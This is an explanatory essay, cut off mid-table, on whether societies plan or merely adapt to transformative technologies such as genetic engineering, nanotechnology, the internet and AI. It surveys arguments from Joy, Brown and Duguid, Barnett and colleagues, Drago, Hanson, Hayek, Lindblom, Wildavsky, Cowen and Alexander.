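# Unplanned adaptation: whether societies steer powerful technologies or adjust to them after they arrive

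## What it means for a technology to arrive unplanned

Unplanned adaptation is a society's adjustment to a technology that nobody decided to introduce on behalf of the society as a whole. Laws, habits and infrastructure change after the technology starts to spread, often in response to harm. Whether a society steers a technology or adjusts to it afterwards matters most when the technology is transformative, meaning that it changes how most people live, work or fight, as farming, steam power and electricity did. Since 2000, much of the debate has been about three potentially transformative technologies: genetic engineering, molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence (AI).

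### Joy's charge and the reply to it

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) for the magazine *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics above all because their products might copy themselves. A bomb goes off only once, but an engineered virus or a self-copying machine multiplies. Nuclear weapons had also required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large-scale work. Joy expected the newer technologies to need no large plant or rare material, which would put comparable destruction within reach of any small group with the right knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

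Such a danger can arise without anyone intending it. Joy described "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" that together produce great power and great danger. Companies driven by profit and competition were developing these technologies, whereas government laboratories had developed nuclear weapons. He therefore warned that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", though he did not think it was too late. He considered emigration into space and defensive shields against each technology but rejected both, the shields because he judged their side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He proposed instead "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

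He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons. He admitted that a wider relinquishment would be much harder to police, because the commercial and military uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are hard to separate. Inspectors would have to examine private companies on an unprecedented scale, compromising trade secrets and privacy, and scientists would need a code of conduct and the courage to report one another.

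John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Bill Joy almost at once. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) took the dangers seriously but objected to Joy's way of forecasting. They argued that governments, courts, markets, professional networks and social movements shape a technology while it shapes them, so a forecaster who looks only at the technology will miss what could slow it down. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), calls this mutual shaping "co-evolution" and mocks the habit of counting "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as though every step after the first were trivial.

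Brown and Duguid's main example is nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium would heat, light and power ordinary homes and would transform society within his own time. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Cost, protest, regulation, military interests and unforeseen engineering trouble had all intervened, and Langer's forecast accounted for none of them. Genetically modified crops were a more recent example. Their advance looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers soon put the companies on the defensive. The maker of StarLink, an engineered maize, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

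The reply is persuasive about forecasts but shows less about control than it seems to. Opposition to modified crops changed what companies did, but the outcome came from boycotts, lawsuits and rules that different people pursued for different reasons, and no one had decided on it for society as a whole. A society can influence a technology at every stage and still have no plan for it. Brown and Duguid also made a version of the error they were criticising. They allowed for change in society but treated the technology as fixed, judging computer science to be almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability and linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Machines that converse fluently have since become ordinary.

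Brown and Duguid also suggested in their reply that warnings like Joy's can be self-unfulfilling, because an alarmed society acts to prevent the predicted disaster. This makes the whole subject harder to test, since a disaster that fails to happen may reflect either a bad forecast or a good warning. They gave Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population would outrun food, as an example of a good warning. The longer version of their reply weakens this example, because it attributes the failure of his prediction to rising farm productivity and the smaller families of industrial cities, neither of which required anyone to heed him.

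### The three technologies and the terms

Genetic engineering is the direct alteration of an organism's genetic material, often by moving genes from one species into another. It had reached farms well before Joy wrote. By his account, more than half the world's soybeans and a third of its maize already carried genes from other forms of life.

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products molecule by molecule, using programmable nanoscale machines that the engineer Eric Drexler called assemblers. Joy called this nanotechnology and thought the breakthrough that would enable it was "quite likely within the next 20 years." The word nanotechnology now also covers nanomaterials, such as very fine particles and coatings.

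*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "advanced AI" to mean AI systems that approach and exceed human capabilities. Joy wrote about robots, but their bodies were incidental to his fear of an intelligent machine that could make improved copies of itself.

Writers on all three use words such as "planned" and "controlled" loosely. The meanings below hold from here on.

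| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding in advance, for a society as a whole, whether, when or how people will develop and use a technology | The Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons work that the United Nations never adopted |
| Steering | Any deliberate act that changes which technologies people develop, in what order, how fast or for what use, whether or not it belongs to a plan | The United States' abandonment of biological weapons |
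| Adaptation | Changes in laws, habits, institutions and infrastructure that reduce a technology's harms or raise its benefits, given that it exists and spreads | Safer roads in a country that already has cars |
| Reactive adaptation | Adaptation that follows harm | Public health measures after an epidemic has begun |
| Proactive adaptation | Adaptation that people prepare before harm | Repairs to computers that would have misread the year 2000 |
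| Diffusion | The spread of a technology into actual use | The growth of the web from about 500 servers in late 1993 to 10,000 a year later |

A single agency, firm or inventor can steer a technology, but planning requires somebody to decide on behalf of everyone, which is why steering is so much easier to find in the historical record. Steering changes what technology exists or who has it, while adaptation takes both as given. For example, a rule that stops a company from releasing an AI model is steering, and training office staff to recognise the fraudulent emails that such a model could write is adaptation.

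Adaptation can be deliberate. Bernardi and colleagues point to the long fall in pedestrian deaths on British roads. Pedestrians became more careful on their own, but speed limits and safety campaigns also helped. "Unplanned adaptation" therefore describes a society with no overall plan for the technology, though many people in it may plan carefully for the parts that affect them.

Diffusion is distinct from two earlier stages, invention and the first working products. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and a technology can stop at any of them. Physicists learned to release nuclear energy, and engineers built power stations with it, but the household reactor never became a product. Most of a technology's social effects come only with diffusion, though much public argument treats invention as the moment of arrival. A society that had no say in the invention may therefore still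 have years to act.

### The internet: many plans and no overall plan

The internet began as a purpose-built research network. Lawrence Roberts published the plan for ARPANET in 1967. The US Defense Department's research agency funded the network, which linked four computers by the end of 1969. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999), written by people who helped build the internet, says that a main purpose was to let researchers share expensive machines. Email came in 1972, when Ray Tomlinson wrote a basic program because the network's developers needed an easy way to coordinate. Email remained the network's largest use for over a decade and went on to change how people collaborate in much of society.

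The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, then built NSFNET to connect academics to supercomputers. The agency made one set of communication rules, TCP/IP, mandatory and required universities that took its money to open their connections to all qualified users. It also barred commercial traffic from the national backbone while urging regional networks to seek commercial customers. The Internet Society publishes a history by the network's builders, and its fuller text calls the growth of private long-distance networks the "predictable (and intended) result" of this policy. In April 1995 the NSF stopped funding the backbone and left national traffic to those private networks. The network had already grown from around 2,000 connected computers in 1986 to more than 2 million by 1993, according to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*.

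Even the absence of rules resulted from people's choices. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* traces the lack of regulation over how networks connect to one another back to the NSF, whose approach contributed to the US communications regulator's decision not to regulate internet services.

The web began as a separate project from the internet. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in March 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to help scientists in different countries share information, and he had a server and a browser working by the end of 1990, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*. When the University of Minnesota stopped giving away servers for Gopher, a rival system, in 1993, Berners-Lee pressed his managers to put the web in the public domain, according to CERN, and on 30 April the laboratory released the code free of royalties. The same year Mosaic,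 a browser developed with help from NSF money, made the web easy to use on ordinary computers. By the end of 1994 the web had 10 million users. It had gone from proposal to mass use in under six years, running on a network that had taken a quarter of a century to develop.

Nearly every step in this history was taken by someone with a purpose. Some of the steering was large-scale, and the NSF's handover to private networks comes close to a plan for who would own the infrastructure. Participants wrote these accounts and may remember more intention than there was, though the NSF was holding conferences on "The Commercialization and Privatization of the Internet" from 1988. In 1962, J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran the defence agency's computer research, had already imagined a network through which everyone could reach data from anywhere.

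None of these people was deciding how the web would change shops, newspapers, courtship or election campaigns, and nobody else had that job. Leiner and colleagues, who helped build the internet, concluded that if it stumbled, it would be because "we cannot set a direction and march collectively into the future".

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls a technology unplanned may mean that nobody chose its arrival, that nobody could have chosen it, or that the outcome would have been better if someone had. Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the others.

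Historical records of decisions can often show whether anyone chose a technology. For the internet, the answer depends on which aspect is meant. People chose the research network, the common protocols and private ownership, but not the social effects.

It is harder to tell whether anybody could have chosen, because that depends on what was possible. Groups at MIT, the RAND Corporation and Britain's National Physical Laboratory all worked on packet switching, the technique of sending data in small separate blocks, between 1961 and 1967 without knowing of one another. Someone would probably have built a network of this kind even if one of those groups had held back. The form it took seems less inevitable. If CERN had charged for the web while the University of Minnesota kept Gopher free, a different system might have spread, perhaps with different consequences.

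Judging whether deliberate planning would have gone better requires a comparison with events that never happened. A committee planning the web in 1990 would quite likely have designed a document system for physicists, because that was the immediate need, and missed most of what later made the web valuable. It might also have insisted on security, which CERN lists among the features that came only as the web was spreading.

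In the dispute of 2000, Joy argued that nobody had chosen the direction of technology, that people still could, and that they would be safer if they did. Brown and Duguid also thought that society could intervene, and they wanted new institutions to help it do so, but they worried that it might choose badly. They warned that exaggerated threats can produce harmful responses, as when Malthus's arithmetic helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

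Four views of unplanned technology answer these questions differently, and an early form of each appears in Joy's essay. The first is that no one steers technology, because competition among firms and states drives development regardless of what any of them would prefer. The second is that societies adapt well enough without a plan. The computer designer Danny Hillis suggested this when he told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The third is that societies can choose which technologies to develop, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons. The fourth is that past adaptation is no guide to the future, because if a technology is powerful enough, a society that does the right thing only after trying everything else may, in Joy's words, "lose the chance to do it at all".

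## The view that no one steers technology

People who believe that no one steers technology accept that inventors, firms and governments make decisions about it. They argue that these decisions change little in the long run, because when one party declines to develop a useful technology, another soon does. Scholars call this view technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society and develops along a course that human choices hardly alter.

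The argument for this view has three premises. Inventors arrive at a new technology soon after its prerequisites exist. Competition then pushes other groups to adopt whatever gives one group an advantage. And nobody has the power to stop all the developers. The conclusion needs all three premises. A technology that many people could invent might still go unused if nobody gained from it, and a world government could in principle ban even a very profitable one.

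### Inventions follow their prerequisites

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert K. Merton, a sociologist of science, later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

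*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) quotes Merton in support of determinism and adds further cases. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

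If any one of these inventors had never lived, the technology would probably have arrived at almost the same time. But the inventors in each pair drew on much the same published science and hoped to sell to the same kinds of customer, so their cases are weaker evidence of what a different society would have invented. A list of duplicated inventions also leaves out inventions that people could have made long before anyone did.

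Barnett and colleagues therefore turn to civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. According to the essay, they still had irrigated farming, rectangular street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago responds to this view with examples of technologies that people could have used but did not. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya laid paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods on their backs rather than to pull carts. He also cites the geared astronomical computer that Greeks built in the second century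 BC, which had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

The wheel is an awkward case for Barnett and colleagues, who list it among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Mesoamericans invented it, but it never spread into practical use, which suggests that separate societies are more likely to invent the same technology than to adopt it widely. A determinist can answer that wheels are common in Mexico City today. Drago calls that kind of reply unfalsifiable, since any gap closes if one waits long enough. Those wheels also came with conquest and trade, so they support the premise about competition, not the one about independent invention.

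In recent cases, the wait between a technology becoming possible and someone building it has sometimes been short. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Drago points out that people made choices that sped this up. Google published the transformer, the design behind such models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the two-year gap does not show how long GPT-4 would have taken without those choices.

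### Rivals have to adopt what works

An invention can sit unused for centuries, so determinists also need to explain why people adopt it. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, proposed an explanation that he called military–economic adaptationism. Opponents of determinism have long argued that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained his idea by adding that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

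Several states could field a new weapon, or several firms could install a new machine, but most would rather not. When one does, it grows stronger or richer, and the others must copy it or lose territory, customers or workers to it. This repeats until the technology is in use everywhere, even if every participant would have preferred a world without it.

Dafoe argued that this holds only under certain conditions, the most important of which is the scale of observation. Someone who follows one firm for five years sees engineers, managers and customers arguing over a design, and any of them may win. Over centuries and whole continents, the groups that chose badly have copied their rivals or disappeared, and the survivors look alike. Brown and Duguid's account of mutual shaping and the determinist's account of a fixed course may therefore both be accurate, at different scales. Dafoe treated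 both as special cases of a broader theory in which some combinations of tools and institutions outlast others, for whatever reason.

The mechanism also weakens when competition does. Japan largely closed itself to the outside world in the seventeenth century and could ignore much of Europe's military progress until American warships arrived in 1853. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, a self-described technodeterminist observes that the Amish still exist despite every modern incentive, whereas in feudal times a more efficient neighbour would have conquered them. Their survival depends on the protection of the state they live in. A whole country that made the same choice would have no protector, so the Amish are a poor model for national policy. They show, however, that institutions can relieve competitive pressure.

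### Nobody can hold everyone back

The economist Robin Hanson argues that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, and that "no one has been driving the tech train". He makes this case in *No One Rules The World*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, in reply to audience members who told him that the future in his book *The Age of Em*, an economy of emulated human minds, could not happen if most people did not want it. He says they are treating social outcomes as an average of individual wishes. If competition drives people towards a result that most of them dislike, they could in principle agree to stop, but Hanson argues that they only dimly understand their options, and that even when they do understand them, each finds it easier to act for local ends than to organise everyone else. He adds that the large organisations that coordination requires are often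 weak, expensive and out of control.

Hanson still thinks people should try to steer, but only slightly. His contest essay *Look Hard, Then Steer Slightly*, which he excerpts in *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, also on Overcoming Bias, compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast, murky river at night. Such a person should look for rocks ahead and swim a little to one side, mindful of having little strength to spare, rather than think about which river would be nicer. In support, he notes that there is no world government and that organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He also makes the stronger claim that the world today is very nearly what it would be if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it, though it is hard to see how anyone could test that.

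The political theorist Langdon Winner described a similar loss of control decades before Hanson. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) doubted that technology follows fixed laws and preferred the term "technological drift". In his account, people develop each technology for a narrow purpose, the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and societies have almost no means of regulating the combined result.

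His best illustration is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to their district in the 1960s for fishing trips. The herders soon adopted the machines because they could round up all the reindeer in one operation. They then gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame, and the reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles, fuel and repairs cost cash, so many families sold their animals and left herding. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal, which none of the herders had chosen when they bought snowmobiles.

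Winner also explains why such choices are hard to reverse. A technology works only if people supply what it needs. A car needs fuel, roads and repair shops, and those need further industries. A society that has adopted a technology must keep making decisions to support it, including some it would have refused at the start.

Hanson thinks nobody intervenes mainly because coordination is difficult. Winner thinks people have also preferred not to ask about the consequences of technology. Many harms that people call unintended, such as rising noise in cities, were easy enough to foresee, and nobody tried to limit them. Societies expect a new technology to bring benefits beyond its original purpose, and they accept unknown harms in exchange. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism". If he is right, part of the drift comes from a habit of mind that people could change without first solving the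 problem of world government.

### How the number of developers matters

A simple calculation shows why determinists put so much weight on there being many developers. Suppose that ten actors work independently and that each has a 5% chance per year of developing some technology. The chance that all ten fail over five years is 0.95 to the fiftieth power (ten actors times five years), or about 8%. With only two actors, it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. In general, the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), where *p* is each actor's yearly chance of success, *n* the number of actors and *t* the number of years.

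| Situation | Still undeveloped after 5 years | Still undeveloped after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actors, 5% a year each | about 8% | practically zero |
| Two actors, 5% a year each | about 60% | under 1% |
| Ten actors, 1% a year each | about 60% | under 1% |
| Ten actors who face a shared obstacle (explained below) | about 50% | about 50% |

The numbers support determinism over the long run. Even two actors who keep trying will almost certainly succeed within fifty years. In the short run, the wait depends heavily on how many actors try and how hard. Going from ten actors to two raises the median wait from about 16 months to nearly seven years. Cutting each actor's yearly chance of success from 5% to 1% has almost the same effect as removing eight of the ten, so partial restraint by everyone can delay the technology almost as long as a complete halt by most.

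The actors' chances are often not independent, because they depend on the same missing piece. In the table's last row, there is a 50% chance that the technology is impossible with existing science. If it is possible, each actor has a 10% chance per year. Each actor's average chance at the start is still 5%, but the technology now has about an even chance of remaining undeveloped, because the actors tend to fail together. A shared law or a frightening accident could also slow all ten at once.

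Actors also react to one another, which can raise or lower the chance that one of them develops the technology. A leader's success may prompt rivals to spend more, while its withdrawal may convince them that they no longer need to compete. The calculation leaves out these reactions because it assumes a constant chance each year. It also covers only the first development of a technology, which may then spread quickly, slowly or not at all.

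Both ends of the table have rough parallels in history. China kept silk-making from reaching Europe until the sixth century, more than 600 years after its silk began to travel the trade routes, even though anyone who learned the secret stood to gain enormously. For much of that time, very few people outside China knew how to raise silkworms. Barnett and colleagues recall that when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers carried the designs abroad, and industries grew up elsewhere in Europe and in the United States.

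### From a conjecture to a strong claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the long-run version of determinism precisely in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The condition excludes a collapse of civilisation or a permanent end to research. The conjecture sets no date and does not predict which machines will provide these capabilities or how people will use them. It could be false if some possible technology is too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or if people continue research forever but always avoid one particular result.

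Barnett and colleagues go much further, arguing that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever anyone now decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers may delay but cannot keep from the valley floor. They apply this to AI and conclude that machines will eventually do virtually every human job. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean one room, they argue, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They also argue that any country that refused such machines would fall far behind.

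Nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped expanding, and human cloning seem to contradict this view. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because other fuels do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. They also think cloning would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against the view.

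These answers narrow the claim from the whole future course of civilisation to technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages to those who adopt them. Drago objects that the narrower claim can never be proved wrong, because a determinist can always decide afterwards that any technology people gave up had offered no decisive advantage. This is a fair objection to the essay, which gives no measure of advantage, but the idea could still be tested. Someone could estimate in advance how quickly a technology would benefit its adopters and how good its substitutes are, and then see whether restraint fails where the estimated advantage is high.

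Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil also have a stake, because their company, Mechanize, works towards fully automating the economy. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to join them and speed up what they consider inevitable. Drago has a stake too, as a cofounder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users and keep them economically useful. These interests don't make either argument wrong. But Drago notes that skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company gains if researchers believe that refusing to do the work would change nothing.

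Beliefs of this kind can spread well beyond engineers. Dotson (2015) examined how everyday experience leads people to see some technologies as unavoidable. The paper extended the analysis to "permissionless innovation", the idea that firms should not need approval before launching something new. If citizens stop expecting a say, officials have less reason to offer one, and the outcome then looks inevitable for reasons unrelated to physics or competition.

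### Timing, order and use

When inventors reach the same technology within a year or a decade of one another, this shows that it was likely to come in that period, but not that it had to come in a particular year, before some other technology or for a particular use. Barnett and colleagues accept that the timing is not fixed. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or leave it to others, and they concede that delay and regulation may be possible. Deliberately changing how fast a technology develops is a form of steering, so even they do not defend the claim that nobody can steer technology.

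People can change the order in which technologies arrive, at least in some cases. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. His larger example is renewable energy, which for a long time cost too much to compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised it anyway, production grew, and costs fell until it could compete. In terms of the stream comparison, the subsidies changed the path of least resistance. The incentives that guide companies today partly result from what earlier governments and investors chose to fund.

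Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could follow the same path and become cheap through wide use before full automation arrives, though he admits this is speculative. Solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, but a tool that needs a worker may never match the cost of a machine that needs none. Barnett and colleagues base their argument on this difference. Drago's example shows that people can sometimes change which technology wins.

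Societies can invent the same technology and use it differently. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but their script had thousands of characters, which made the type expensive to use, and printing with it changed society much less than it did in Europe. A determinist can reply that digital typesetting has since removed the difference, but the difference affected people's lives for centuries before that.

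The same applies to delay. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a technodeterminist, compares how British colonies became independent. The empire was too costly to last, so they would have become independent in any case. Canada and Australia withdrew from British rule slowly and calmly, but in India the end of empire displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The paper argues that, similarly, even if a highly automated economy is certain, getting there faster leaves society less time to adapt and prepare.

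In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed there was about a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He and his colleagues expect people to live well on other income, such as investments and government transfers. Those arrangements would have to exist before wages fell, so the date of automation matters even to someone who is sure it will come.

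Delay also does harm. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to produce medical cures that would greatly extend billions of lives, and every year of waiting would postpone them. *Water Above the Ocean* agrees that slowing progress does harm, and predicts that campaigns against self-driving cars will lead to deaths. But it says that those who speed up AI should argue that the gain is worth the added risk instead of presenting themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

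## The view that societies adapt well enough without a plan

A society in which nobody controls technology could still do well if it adapted as fast as technology changed. The economist Robin Hanson, who argues that nobody controls technology, thinks this is roughly what happens. In *Assimilated Futures*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he calls it "backwards" to worry that technology will change faster than society can adapt, because society's ability to adapt is one of the main limits on how fast people adopt new technologies.

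On this view, a new machine changes daily life only when people use it, and most people use it only after they learn how, find a purpose for it and rearrange their work around it. A society that is slow to do these things will also be slow to adopt the machine, so disruption should arrive at a pace people can manage.

Hanson draws on a 2012 post by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued that successful products hardly change what their users experience, however radical the technology inside them. An airline passenger travels at 500 miles an hour, but an ancestor could have felt most of the same sensations on a fast boat. Rao called this "manufactured normalcy". Designers work to preserve it, and products that disrupt it tend to fail. Hanson therefore expects people in the future to find their own world ordinary. He later added that fundamental features of society may eventually change, but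 slowly enough that most will survive into the medium term.

Rao rejected the strongest version of this idea, that futures arrive only if people can cope with them. His counter-example was obesity. Food became abundant before people discovered that many of them could not handle it. Eating more required no training or reorganisation, and the harm took years to appear, so nothing slowed adoption.

### Knowledge that no planner has

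Hanson's argument concerns the pace of change. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to think that unplanned adjustment can also be better than planned adjustment. Economists were then arguing over whether a central authority should direct the whole economy. Hayek said that everyone involved wanted planning but disagreed about whether one authority or many separate people should do it.

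Hayek argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock of some part or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge cannot easily pass it to a ministry, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. He concluded that decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

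That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek used the market for tin to show how prices supply the information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and users economise. Some switch to other materials, whose prices rise in turn, and people begin to replace those too. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, although only a handful know the cause.

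Engineers may understand a new harvesting machine better than any farmer does, but each farmer knows whether it suits their own fields and whether the money would be better spent on drainage. If thousands of farmers decide separately, some will buy too early and others too late, and their neighbours can learn from both.

The argument is weaker for dangerous technologies. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he thought this a small part of the knowledge an economy needs. Scientific knowledge is a much larger part of what a society needs to judge an engineered virus. Prices also carry information only about things that somebody pays for. If a factory owner pays nothing for the damage done by smoke, the factory's accounts will not show that damage.

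### Policy by small corrections

Governments deal with harms that markets miss, and they too can act without an overall plan. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an official responsible for policy on inflation. The official could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and removing all public controls. Alternatively, the official could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals and ignore the rest for the moment.

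Lindblom thought the comprehensive method works only for very simple problems. He argued that in practice most officials make "successive limited comparisons". They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, adopt one of them and revise it when its faults appear. The speed limits and safety campaigns that helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain are corrections of this sort, and they did not require anyone to decide in 1900 what place the car should have in British life.

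An official who ignores most values will overlook some serious consequences. Lindblom answered, according to *Assessing incrementalism*, a later study of his ideas, that every important interest has a group watching over it. Unions protest if a policy threatens jobs, and savers if it threatens their savings. He believed that bargaining among such groups often takes more of society's values into account than any single analyst could.

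Unplanned adaptation works best when mistakes are small enough to correct and the people they hurt can make themselves heard. A new technology can fail to meet both conditions. Its victims may be scattered, unaware of the cause or not yet born, and by the time a watchdog takes up their case, the technology may be too widespread to change easily.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to physical danger. He contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, for example by banning a drug before anyone sells it. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them, and a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases is one form of it.

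Wildavsky thought resilience is usually a better strategy than trying to predict and prevent dangers. Many serious dangers, perhaps most, come as surprises, and a society that has spent its money guarding against the dangers it predicted may have little left to deal with one it didn't. People also discover safer practices by taking risks and learning from the results, so a government that requires proof of safety before any trial prevents the trials needed to produce that proof.

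Wildavsky also argued that wealth makes people safer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains in *Risks in the Modern World* that richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. An expensive regulation makes people poorer, so it may cause deaths as well as prevent them. Wildavsky wanted every such regulation to prevent more deaths than it caused.

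Wildavsky preferred resilience, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Preparing for surprises matters less if people can foresee a danger and know a safe way to prevent it, and people can learn from an error only if enough of them survive it. His reasoning therefore suggests that anticipation makes most sense for dangers that are both foreseeable and very large. Bill Joy believed that self-copying technologies were dangers of this kind, so someone could accept all of Wildavsky's reasoning and still side with Joy about engineered viruses.

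### Cowen, Alexander and the meaning of uncertainty

People disagree about whether anyone can foresee the danger of AI at all. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can. His main example is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, contributed to Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of these effects, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the press.

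He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific long-run scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He distrusts long chains of argument that end in catastrophe. He thinks destruction is easier to describe than a functioning future society, so people who keep speculating become steadily more pessimistic.

Cowen also argues that refusing AI would not keep the world as it is. Most Americans alive today have known only a period of physical safety and little radical technological change, and he believes this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. He thinks a country that held back would face upheaval anyway, would miss the benefits of AI, and might fall behind China. He sees no realistic prospect of international agreement. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and has funded some of it. The interview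 description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) adds the political objection that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, and people would not be reassured by having no idea what it would do.

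Alexander considers several ways to rescue Cowen's argument. One is to estimate the risk from history. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests that the risk from another is close to zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests that the risk from a more intelligent successor is close to 100%. The historical record doesn't establish which comparison is right. Another way is to argue that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. This fails because anyone can lengthen a list of outcomes by splitting them more finely, and the outcomes need not be equally likely.

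Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. He also claimed that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this rule has the same flaw he finds in counting outcomes. A person with no idea whether AI will kill everyone, enrich everyone or do neither cannot give each outcome 50%, because the total would exceed 100%.

People can also be confident about particular failures while uncertain about the distant future. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, observed that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect society over a century. Many warnings about AI are narrower claims of this kind, and Cowen's examples of failed long-range prediction are not evidence against them.

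Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but he does not address Cowen's claim that holding back is also dangerous. That claim needs its own evidence about how much would be lost by delaying and whether other countries would also slow down.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more detailed reason to expect societies to adjust successfully. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They reject technological determinism and describe their forecast as the median outcome, not a certainty.

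They divide the path from invention to diffusion into four stages. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with AI that writes software. The last column of the table summarises what the two researchers think slows each stage.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
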